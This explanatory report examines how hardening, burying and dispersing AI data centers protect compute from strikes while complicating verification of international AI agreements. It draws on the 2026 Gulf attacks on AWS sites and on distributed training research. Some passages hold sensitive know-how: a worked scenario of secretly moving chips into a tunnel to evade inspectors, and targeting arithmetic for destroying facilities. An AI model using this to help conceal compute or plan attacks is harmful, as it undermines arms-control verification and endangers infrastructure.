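# Burying, Hardening and Dispersing Data Centers Under AI Agreements

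## Why protecting a data center can conflict with an AI agreement

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. Some researchers and politicians want states to agree on limits for the largest of these sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles. Each party would then need to know where the other's big sites are and, at least roughly, what they are doing. But a large data center is also a tempting target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries might target data centers to harm their rivals, a possibility that has been hard to dismiss since the March 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf.

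A government that fears bombs or sabotage can harden a data center with blast walls, a thick roof or burial, so that a given attack does less damage. It can also disperse its computing capacity over many sites, so that no single attack destroys most of it. Both measures aim at survivability, the share of capacity that keeps working after an attack or that engineers can restore quickly. But buried or dispersed sites may also be harder to find and inspect, and a government that wanted to cheat on an agreement would do much of the same construction.

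### What a large AI data center consists of

Most of the chips that do the computing are graphics processors or close relatives of them. To compare sites, analysts usually convert the chips at each one into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A server typically holds about eight chips, and servers fill racks. Dense cabling connects the racks because training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results.

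An H100-equivalent needs roughly 1 to 1.5 kW, including servers and networking, which is about the average draw of an American household. A site with 100,000 of them needs 100 to 150 MW. That power arrives over high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. In a power cut, batteries supply the site for the first moments, then diesel generators or gas turbines take over.

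Nearly all of the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Water or air carries the heat from the chips to chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans, usually on the roof or in the yard. Fiber-optic cables link the halls to one another and the site to the outside world. A builder can put the chips almost anywhere, including under a mountain, but the site still has to bring in power and release heat.

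### Why states might want a limit, and what they have agreed

The case for limiting AI begins with dangers that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and could escape human control. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But a state that limits its AI alone may fall behind, so governments may refuse any limit unless they can check that their rivals keep it too.

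Chips are the obvious thing for an AI agreement to control because they are physical, expensive and come from very few places, whereas anyone can copy software in seconds. The *Summary* of a draft treaty against superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, traces most AI chips to Nvidia's designs, the factories of the Taiwanese firm TSMC and machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. An agreement might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or require certain tests before a company releases one widely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with such a rule is a separate problem from finding a rule that makes anyone safer.

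As of early December 2026, no agreement between states set a binding limit on AI computing. The United States and China had begun talks on AI and planned a hotline. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit that month to continue it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the American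 announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a call, or what the two sides would tell each other.

The US-China talks added little in November that anyone could verify. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "still a work in progress" in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the alert channel and an exchange of testing methods as still to come. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China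 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could not report what they contain or when they would take effect. The two presidents are due to meet next in Miami on 14 and 15 December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

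Britain wants the G20 to agree on an AI pact at the Manchester summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the four safeguards the prime minister proposed, none of which caps computing: human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit. Few people know what form the pact would take, and the United States and China would have to agree to it, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, lists a bill before Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and an American law would not bind China.

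The closest numerical threshold in force or in preparation is unilateral. The US planned to require export licenses for AI chips going to foreign data centers that could serve customers from China and other embargoed countries. The threshold in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* corresponds to about 750 H100s, or roughly 1 MW of demand. China never agreed to this rule, which gives neither country a right to inspect the other's data centers.

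Opinions differ on whether a real limit could follow. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that even the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. For now, the conflict between protection and verification is a planning problem. It already matters because buildings last for decades, so a state that builds underground before any agreement exists will still have those facilities when it negotiates one.

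### How one state would check another

A government would start by reporting its large facilities, known as declared sites, including where they are, what they are for and, presumably, how many chips they hold. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs: confirming that the declared computing is what the government claims, and confirming that there is no undeclared computing, whether in spare capacity at a known site, in a hidden data center or in a large scattered collection of chips.

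Satellite images are mostly useful for finding data centers. They can show a new substation or a row of cooling units, and they can confirm that a building is at its declared location. They can't show what the chips inside are computing, which is presumably why Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

Those stronger methods mostly need access to the machines. In a working paper from the research organization RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. A verifier could compare the readings with the workload that the operator claims to have run, ideally without seeing the model itself. These checks are not ready for use against a determined cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain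 possible to circumvent them until research makes substantial progress. Governments could start sooner with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. How well those would work depends on how many insiders know of a violation and how loyal they are.

Chip tracking gives inspectors a running total to compare with the chips they find. Suppose factory and customs records show that a country has received one million H100-equivalents, and inspectors find 940,000 at declared sites. The other 60,000 might be broken, spread over small offices, or running in an undeclared hall that draws 60 to 90 MW. Inspectors can tell from the records that some chips are unaccounted for, but not where to look for them.

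National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites, which it uses to check another state's compliance with an arms control agreement without entering that state's territory. The term entered treaty language in 1972 with the agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow. Those agreements also banned deliberate concealment, meaning measures that a party takes on purpose and that impede verification by national technical means. A measure must meet both conditions to count. Cloud cover impedes a satellite but isn't deliberate, while a camouflage net hung to hide something doesn't impede verification if the satellite's sensors can see through it.

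The SALT missile negotiators had an advantage because they were limiting launchers, which satellites can count. An AI agreement might limit what chips do, and a state could then prevent verification just by keeping inspectors out of a data center, even if satellites could see the building.

### What a protective measure does to the check

A protective measure can reduce damage, hide a site's existence or purpose, or keep inspectors out, and it often does more than one of these at once. Reducing damage does not by itself make verification harder, since a thicker roof over a declared hall leaves the same chips in the same place. Hiding a site keeps verifiers from finding undeclared computing. Keeping inspectors out of a known site prevents them from attaching network taps or power sensors to the machines, so they have to take everything inside on trust.

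Owners have legitimate reasons to restrict visits, since the models and code inside are worth stealing. Inspectors can work with managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets, such as shrouded equipment or restricted routes. But Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspection practice allows a presumption of guilt against a state that will not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make an outright refusal a violation in itself.

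Take a declared data center with 50,000 H100-equivalents in ordinary halls at the edge of a city. Its government, worried about missiles, moves the machines into a tunnel under a nearby mountain. Suppose it announces the move beforehand, updates its declaration, and lets inspectors walk the tunnel while it is still empty and again once the racks are running. The substation and the cooling plant stand in the open near the entrance. A missile now does far less harm to the chips, and other states know about as much as they did before. (Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a 2025 proposal in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage or strike the project, would object even to this, because it weakens the threat.)

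Now suppose the government tells nobody. It keeps the lights and a few fans on in the old halls, runs the power cable underground, releases the heat into a river and describes the tunnel as a road project. The same rock that protects the chips now also hides the site and its purpose, so inspectors cannot ask to visit because they do not know the site exists.

The government might also declare the tunnel and then close it as a military area. Other states would know where it is and could estimate how many chips it holds from its power supply of 50 to 75 MW, but they could not learn what those chips were doing.

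Real cases would probably be less clear, because even an openly declared tunnel hides some activity from satellites. On the surface, an extra hall is visible while builders are still pouring the floor. An extra chamber deep in the rock may go unnoticed unless the excavated stone or added cooling reveals it. Even honest burial therefore shifts work from satellites to inspectors, who would have to keep coming back. Their visits carry a risk for the host. A rival's satellites have probably already found a site this large, but an inspector who measures the tunnel also learns where the entrances, cables and cooling pipes are, which would help an attacker. A government that sincerely fears attack may refuse inspections for that reason, and other states would have little way to tell its refusal from that of a government that is cheating.

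## How hardening and burial protect a data center, and what they cost

### What the Iranian drones broke

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. The best guide to the damage is Amazon's own account, quoted at length in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) gives the same count but describes all three as struck. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) lists three damaged sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

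Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fire suppression. At one UAE site the impact started a fire, and firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators, so backup power could not keep the site running, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. An internal Amazon document described in JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* records 3 to 4 cm of water inside one facility and 19 server racks offline. That was an early count, but 19 racks is very little for a large cloud site. Losing power distribution or cooling can stop a data center even if its servers survive, as Mint's *Decoded* points out.

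Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers, so that one zone can take over if a local fire or power cut disables another. But the standard recovery plans failed when the drones impaired two of the three UAE zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers whose only backup was in a neighboring zone were left without a working one.

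Amazon first estimated that recovery would take at least a day, then warned on 2 March that it would be "prolonged". On 30 April it told customers to expect several more months of disruption and said that billing remained suspended (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). Most customers had already moved by 15 September, when Amazon gave up on restoring any data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

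The first drones probably didn't cause all of that. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline, and cruise missiles hit the Bahraini site months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The third UAE zone was working normally in early March, but Amazon's September update lists it as affected. A long war gives an attacker time to strike again, so a building may have to survive several attacks.

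### Screens, walls and roofs

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, that most security standards for data centers deal with people trying to get in through the door. The cheapest protection against drones is a screen or net. Blast pressure falls quickly with distance, so a mesh that sets off a small warhead several meters from a generator may save the generator. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and overhead nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. The overhead nets are harder to reconcile with an AI agreement, because a net that hides the cooling yard from a drone operator may also hide it from a satellite.

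Blast walls are concrete or packed-earth barriers around the building or its outdoor equipment. They stop fragments and weaken the blast from a nearby explosion on the ground, so they might have helped in Bahrain. They do little against a drone that dives onto the roof.

A typical data center roof is a light deck that keeps out the weather and often carries cooling equipment. Replacing it with half a meter of reinforced concrete adds about 1.2 tonnes per square meter, or 24,000 tonnes over a hall of 20,000 m². The building then needs stronger foundations and more columns, although the operator wants open floor. This is feasible in a new building but usually impractical in an existing one. The concrete roof could stop many small drones, but a large missile or a bomb designed to penetrate concrete could still get through.

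Operators can also try to stop a weapon before it reaches the data center. But Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids private companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and that some newer drones have no radio control link to jam. Air defense therefore has to come largely from governments.

### How much a stronger building changes the odds

Military planners use a standard formula to estimate the chance that one weapon destroys its target. It needs two distances. The lethal radius is how close the weapon must land to destroy the target, which depends on both the warhead and the strength of the building. The median miss distance is the distance from the aim point within which half of the weapons land. The formula is:

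chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

If the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, which is what "median" means. The square comes from assuming that shots scatter around the aim point in a two-dimensional bell curve.

If a weapon has a lethal radius of 400 m and a median miss distance of 200 m, the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and 0.5⁴ is 0.0625, so the weapon has a 94% chance of destroying the target. If the owner strengthens the building until the lethal radius is only 200 m, the chance drops to 50%. To get back to 94%, the attacker has to fire four weapons instead of one, assuming their misses are independent.

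Halving the lethal radius of a large explosion is a big gain, but it takes a lot of concrete. Close to the explosion, peak pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so the building must withstand about eight times the pressure. The attacker can cancel the gain by halving the miss distance from 200 m to 100 m.

Distances of hundreds of meters come from Cold War calculations about nuclear warheads and missile silos. Guided weapons today may miss by only a few meters. If the median miss is 5 m, the owner must reduce the lethal radius to 5 m for an even chance of survival, and to 2.5 m to cut the chance of destruction to 16%. A thick roof can plausibly do that against a small drone warhead, but much less plausibly against a half-tonne one.

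The formula treats the target as a single point that either survives or doesn't, but a large data center campus covers many hectares, and a drone that misses the server hall by 100 m may hit the substation. The formula also assumes that every weapon arrives and explodes. If air defenses stop half of them, the 94% becomes 47%, and air defenses may be a cheaper way to get that reduction than concrete.

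### Shallow burial and deep rock

For shallow burial, builders dig a pit, cast a concrete box in it and cover the box with soil. Three meters of soil weigh 5 to 6 tonnes per square meter, so the box needs a far stronger roof than an ordinary data hall. The soil stops fragments and absorbs much of the blast from anything that explodes on the surface. But if a bomb penetrates the soil before exploding, the soil can increase the damage because it carries more of the shock to the walls than air would. Designers can put a concrete slab near the surface to set off or break up the bomb early. Shallow burial should work well against drones and many missiles, but a bomb built to penetrate bunkers may defeat it.

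An accurate bomb can get through a moderately thick roof, but accuracy alone isn't enough to destroy a hall under enough rock. For example, a bomb's shock might wreck anything within 50 m of the point where it explodes. If the hall is 30 m below that point, the bomb still has to land within 40 m of it horizontally (the sides of the triangle are 30, 40 and 50 m). If the hall is more than 50 m below, even a perfect hit can't wreck it.

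The attacker can still use a bomb that penetrates deeper, or drop several into the same hole, as the United States did at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in June 2025. It can also attack the buried hall's connections to the surface instead of the hall itself.

### What a tunnel leaves exposed

A buried data center that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10°C, the site needs about 2.4 m³ of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. Air cooling with the same temperature rise would need roughly 8,000 m³ of air per second. Either way, large pipes or shafts have to reach a river, the sea or cooling equipment in the open. The operator could store cold water underground, but one day's supply would be about 200,000 m³, which may well take up as much space as the chips need.

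The power supply is similarly exposed because high-voltage lines cross open country and the substation usually stands outdoors. Engineers can put transformers and generators inside rock, but generators need air, an exhaust and fuel. Diesel generators producing 100 MW burn about 600,000 liters a day, so an underground data center that has lost its power lines can run only until its tanks are empty. Fiber-optic cables are easier to bury along several routes, and a training run can continue for a while without them if the data is already on site. The entrances are also vulnerable because rubble can trap staff and block repairs.

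Burial therefore protects the chips better than it keeps them running. An attacker can stop the site the same day by destroying its substation and cooling intake, without damaging any servers. Still, chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center and, for a country under export controls, the hardest to replace. According to Mint, Ukrainian drones in October 2026 hit three data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex that housed supercomputers built on American Nvidia chips, which Russia has struggled to buy since 2022. In a tunnel, those chips might have survived and been ready to restart once the power came back.

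How soon that happens depends on spare parts. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a buyer may wait two years or more. A careful owner would keep spares inside the tunnel, dig several entrances with bends and blast doors, and bring in power and water by separate routes. Without these measures, the tunnel protects the hardware but does very little to keep the data center running.

### The underground data centers that exist

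Companies in the United States, Europe and China already run data centers in former mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. Most are small compared with AI data centers. Pionen, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened in 2008, occupies about 1,100 m² of a former civil-defense shelter under some 30 m of granite in Stockholm. Its backup engines can supply about 1.5 MW.

Two of the largest underground data centers are in Norway and China. Lefdal, in a former mine on the Norwegian coast, uses cold water from a fjord, and its operator has advertised room for about 120,000 m² of floor and 200 MW. The Chinese company Tencent dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou for a site designed to hold around 300,000 servers. If these are ordinary servers drawing 300 to 500 W each, the full site would need 90 to 150 MW. Both power figures are planned capacities, and the actual loads may be well below them.

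Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, is supposed to reach 1 GW. At 1 to 1.5 kW each, that would power roughly 670,000 to a million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take nearly 700 data centers the size of Pionen, or five the size of a full Lefdal.

A gigawatt site underground may still be possible despite this gap. Most owners went underground because a suitable hole already existed, and few needed a gigawatt. Quebec's Robert-Bourassa power station houses more than 5 GW of hydroelectric generators in a cavern, so engineers know how to move that much electricity through rock. But a hydroelectric plant sends nearly all of its energy out through cables, while a data center must remove nearly all of its energy as heat, and nobody is known to have done that underground at anything like this scale.

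### Does burial cost hundreds of billions of dollars?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that deep burial is too slow and expensive to rescue a bid for AI dominance. They estimate, without giving a source for either figure, that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center and that total spending would be "several hundreds of billions". The claim matters for their proposal because states can threaten data centers only if rivals can't cheaply put them out of reach.

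The first gigawatt of the UAE project is supposed to cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure is a baseline for estimating what it would cost to put the same gigawatt inside a mountain.

Burying a one-gigawatt data center would require removing between 2 and 6 million m³ of rock, if the caverns average 10 m in height. The upper figure is based on Lefdal's advertised 120,000 m² for 200 MW, which scales up to 600,000 m² for a gigawatt. The lower figure assumes 200,000 m², which might be enough because AI racks use much more power per square meter than older servers.

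Norway's Gjøvik Olympic Cavern Hall, an ice rink blasted out of a hill for the 1994 Winter Games, gives an idea of the price of excavation. Builders removed about 140,000 m³ of rock, and the project cost around 135 million kroner including fittings, or roughly $140 per cubic meter at the exchange rate of the time. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly $300, which puts the hole for a gigawatt data center at $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Norway has good rock and efficient tunnelers, so excavation could cost more elsewhere. At a pessimistic $1,000 per cubic meter, the larger hole would cost $6 billion, a fifth of the price of the original project.

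Power and cooling systems are probably a bigger cost concern than excavation. An ordinary data center costs very roughly $12 million per megawatt excluding chips, so the building and its equipment account for about $12 billion of a gigawatt site. If working underground tripled this, the extra $24 billion, plus $6 billion for excavation, would double the cost of the project to $60 billion. That is a large sum, but far less than several hundred billion.

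A much larger project could cost that much. At the UAE price, a ten-gigawatt site would cost $300 billion above ground, mostly because of the chips. Since Hendrycks and colleagues' figure covers total spending on the world's largest supercomputer, it may be right for a site of that size. But it would then be a poor measure of the cost of burial, because the owner would have to spend most of the money anyway.

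The delay is easier to believe. If crews work at ten tunnel faces at once, each 150 m² in cross-section, and advance 4 m a day at each, they remove 6,000 m³ a day. At that rate, 2 million m³ takes a little over a year of working days, and 6 million takes more than three. Surveys and access tunnels come before this, and installing the data center comes after, though some of these stages can overlap. Three to six years seems reasonable for the whole job, against perhaps a year and a half for the early phases of an ordinary site, so burial might take two to four times as long.

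Deep sites without road access take longer to excavate. At the Sanford laboratory in South Dakota, workers took about three years to remove 800,000 tons of rock for a neutrino experiment, hoisting it up a shaft roughly a mile deep. The hole for a gigawatt data center would be at least seven times as large. A suitable disused mine would save most of the digging, but few are near a gigawatt of spare power and a large supply of cold water.

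A delay of a few years may hurt an AI developer more than the extra expense. Chips improve quickly, and a rival building above ground could install a couple of new generations before the tunnel is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues add that enlarging a finished tunnel tenfold would be prohibitively difficult and that rivals could sabotage the project during the long construction phase. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage the finished data center. The owner could excavate spare halls in advance, but it would have to guess years ahead how much space and cooling future chips will need.

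These estimates are rough, and unexpectedly difficult rock could easily double some of them. But they suggest that cost alone wouldn't stop a determined government from burying a gigawatt of data center capacity. The time needed is a stronger obstacle, though a government can overcome it by starting before a crisis.

### What has changed since March 2026

The UAE is the clearest case of a government reconsidering its plans. Officials began their review soon after the first Iranian attacks, and sources told The Straits Times that the original 26 km² campus will now likely become a network of sites. Officials are considering putting some halls underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as military files, inside mountains. The country is mostly flat desert, so sites deep in rock would have to be in the north or northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, though shallow burial is possible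 in far more places.

Three of the sources said interceptors and jamming equipment are becoming part of the design. Another expects blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling, which would address the kind of damage Amazon suffered. None of these measures is in a published plan, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a decision or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

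Secrecy about the location had already failed. The site of Stargate UAE had not been public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show where it was being built, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. Iran, the state most likely to attack the site, apparently knew where it was. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

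Amazon has concentrated on getting customers out by advising them to move their work to other regions. It says it is replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and will give another update on Bahrain in early 2027. In its September statements, it promised replacement equipment but did not mention stronger buildings. Potential tenants may want stronger protection. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress with the UAE.

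The first phase in Abu Dhabi is going ahead with some modifications to protect it from air attack, and its first 200 MW were due to come online in 2026. Any move underground would mostly affect the later phases, for which planners can still choose different sites.

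## How dispersal protects computing capacity, and where it breaks down

Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into a network of sites would protect its computing capacity even if none of the halls were hardened.

### One large site or twenty small ones

Suppose a country has 1 GW of AI computing and its enemy has five weapons, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. If all the capacity is at one site, the enemy fires all five at it. The site survives only if every weapon fails, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

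If the country has twenty sites of 50 MW instead, the enemy does best by aiming each weapon at a different one. On average it destroys 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 sites, or 225 MW, which leaves 775 MW. When there are at least as many sites as weapons, and the sites are equal in size, the formula is:

expected share surviving = 1 − (weapons × chance of destruction) / number of sites

| Number of sites | Size of each | Expected share surviving five weapons |
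|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 0.001% |
| 5 | 200 MW | 10% |
| 10 | 100 MW | 55% |
| 20 | 50 MW | 77.5% |
| 200 | 5 MW | 97.75% |

To match this with armor, the owner of a single site would have to cut each weapon's chance of success from 90% to about 5%, which would give the site a 77.5% chance of surviving all five. Under the planners' formula for miss distances, that means shrinking each weapon's lethal radius almost sevenfold. Even then, one successful weapon would destroy all of the owner's capacity, whereas an owner with twenty sites can lose at most a quarter of its capacity to five weapons.

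An enemy can respond by buying more weapons, and twenty of them would destroy 90% of the capacity again. At the UAE project's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, each 50 MW site is worth $1.5 billion, hundreds of times the cost of a typical cruise missile. Dispersal therefore helps most against an enemy that is short of weapons or can't get many past air defenses.

The calculation doesn't require any secrecy. The enemy in the example knows where all twenty sites are, and 77.5% of the capacity survives anyway.

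### What the sites have in common

The formula holds only if destroying one site leaves the others working. Suppose the twenty sites draw their power from only five substations, with four sites on each. An enemy that fires at the substations will black out 90% of the capacity on average. The chips survive, but the country is no better off than if it had five sites until engineers replace the transformers.

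Fiber can create the same problem. Several sites may connect to outside networks through one duct beside a highway, and a saboteur with a digger could cut them all off without going near a data center.

All twenty sites probably also use the same software to schedule jobs and control cooling, so a hacker or a faulty update might stop all of them at once. A 10% chance of this during a war lowers the expected share surviving from 77.5% to about 70%, and adding more sites cannot raise it above 90%. Recovery depends more on spare parts. If three sites lose the same type of transformer and the country has one spare, two of them may wait years for a replacement, although a dispersed operator can take parts from sites that are beyond repair.

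Putting sites farther apart makes some of these shared failures less likely, but the law may limit how far apart they can be. When the Gulf strikes disabled two zones at once, some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data to a working region abroad, as TeleGeography explains. A small country that requires such data to stay within its borders may have to keep all its sites within range of the same enemy.

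### Running models and training them

Running a finished model is easy to spread across many sites. A copy of even a large model usually fits in one server or a few racks, and the copies don't need to communicate with one another. Users' requests can go to any working site, and a site 1,000 km away adds only about 5 milliseconds in each direction. An operator that loses a quarter of its sites can still handle roughly three quarters of its requests.

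Training is harder to disperse because thousands of chips have to work on one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Usually, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and computes a gradient, a suggested change to every parameter. The groups average their gradients, apply the same update, and only then start the next batch, so a single broken chip can hold up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days without anyone attacking it.

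Some ways of dividing the work need far more communication than others. NVIDIA recommends against splitting a single layer of the model between distant sites, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Giving each site its own share of the data or its own block of layers is more practical.

Some of what companies now call training is closer to running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the operator adjusts it to favor the attempts that scored best. Distant sites can generate those attempts separately. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a shift from a single large training job to several kinds of work with different requirements. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, generating attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How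 far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). As this kind of training grows, more of a developer's work should survive the loss of a few sites.

### Training one model across distant sites

To train a single model across distant sites, engineers can either install very high-capacity cables or make the sites exchange data less often. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* includes a detailed design with such cables, intended to find enough electricity rather than to survive an attack. It puts 23 data centers, totaling 10 GW, next to underused gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber.

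The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the sites have to send about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits) over every link after each batch. The links carry 6 petabits per second, so sending the data takes about 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. Each batch takes almost 5 seconds to process, so the exchange lengthens training by at most 5%. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

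The five weapons from the earlier example would leave about 80% of this capacity if the sites were equal in size. But the network is a weak point, as Epoch AI acknowledges. After one cut, data can still go the other way around the ring, though more slowly. Two cuts in different places split the sites into two groups that can't reach each other, and nobody can guard 4,800 km of cable. An operator that wanted the network to survive an attack would have to pay for extra routes.

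Microsoft has built a smaller network of this kind. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart and each hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes several sites working on one training job. *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Scott Guthrie as saying that the company's long-distance network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, a fifteenth of what each link in Epoch AI's design would carry. Microsoft is describing its own product here, and an independent measurement of how much speed is lost to distance would be more informative.

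The best-known way to exchange data less often is DiLoCo, a method from Google. Each site trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps, and then the sites combine their changes. Waiting 500 steps between exchanges cuts the traffic 500-fold, but the copies drift apart in the meantime. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) measures the delay and also reports a 24-hour run with a small model on three supercomputers: Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. Communication took 90 to 99 seconds per round, even when the number of steps between exchanges varied twentyfold. Longer intervals therefore waste less time but increase the drift.

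Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), is probably the most relevant to survival. The sites no longer wait for one another. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are working and sends back the result. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds, the system did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures. A conventional system that can drop broken chips and continue with the rest managed 58%.

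The researchers also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight groups in one place. Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved any extra bandwidth. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of what Epoch AI's design needs for its much larger model.

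Scattered chip failures aren't much like a missile strike, but Douillard reports that training also continued when entire groups dropped out and later rejoined. With eight equal sites, the five weapons would leave about 44% of the capacity, and every surviving site would have a full copy of the model. The enemy might do better by destroying the computers that run the central program. The operator could presumably restart that program elsewhere, but only if it had prepared a backup.

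Other groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s. No machine held more than one of the model's seven parts, so destroying every copy of one part would have stopped the run until the operators restored that part from a backup. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model, also trained over the internet, that performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

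Slow links can still leave machines idle most of the time. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports an experiment that imitated connections between South Africa, Brazil, western Europe and Norway, at 580 to 940 megabits per second. Using a standard version of DiLoCo, the machines spent 65.8% of their time waiting for data exchanges. The fastest chip spent another 20.9% waiting for slower ones, so it did useful work only about 13% of the time.

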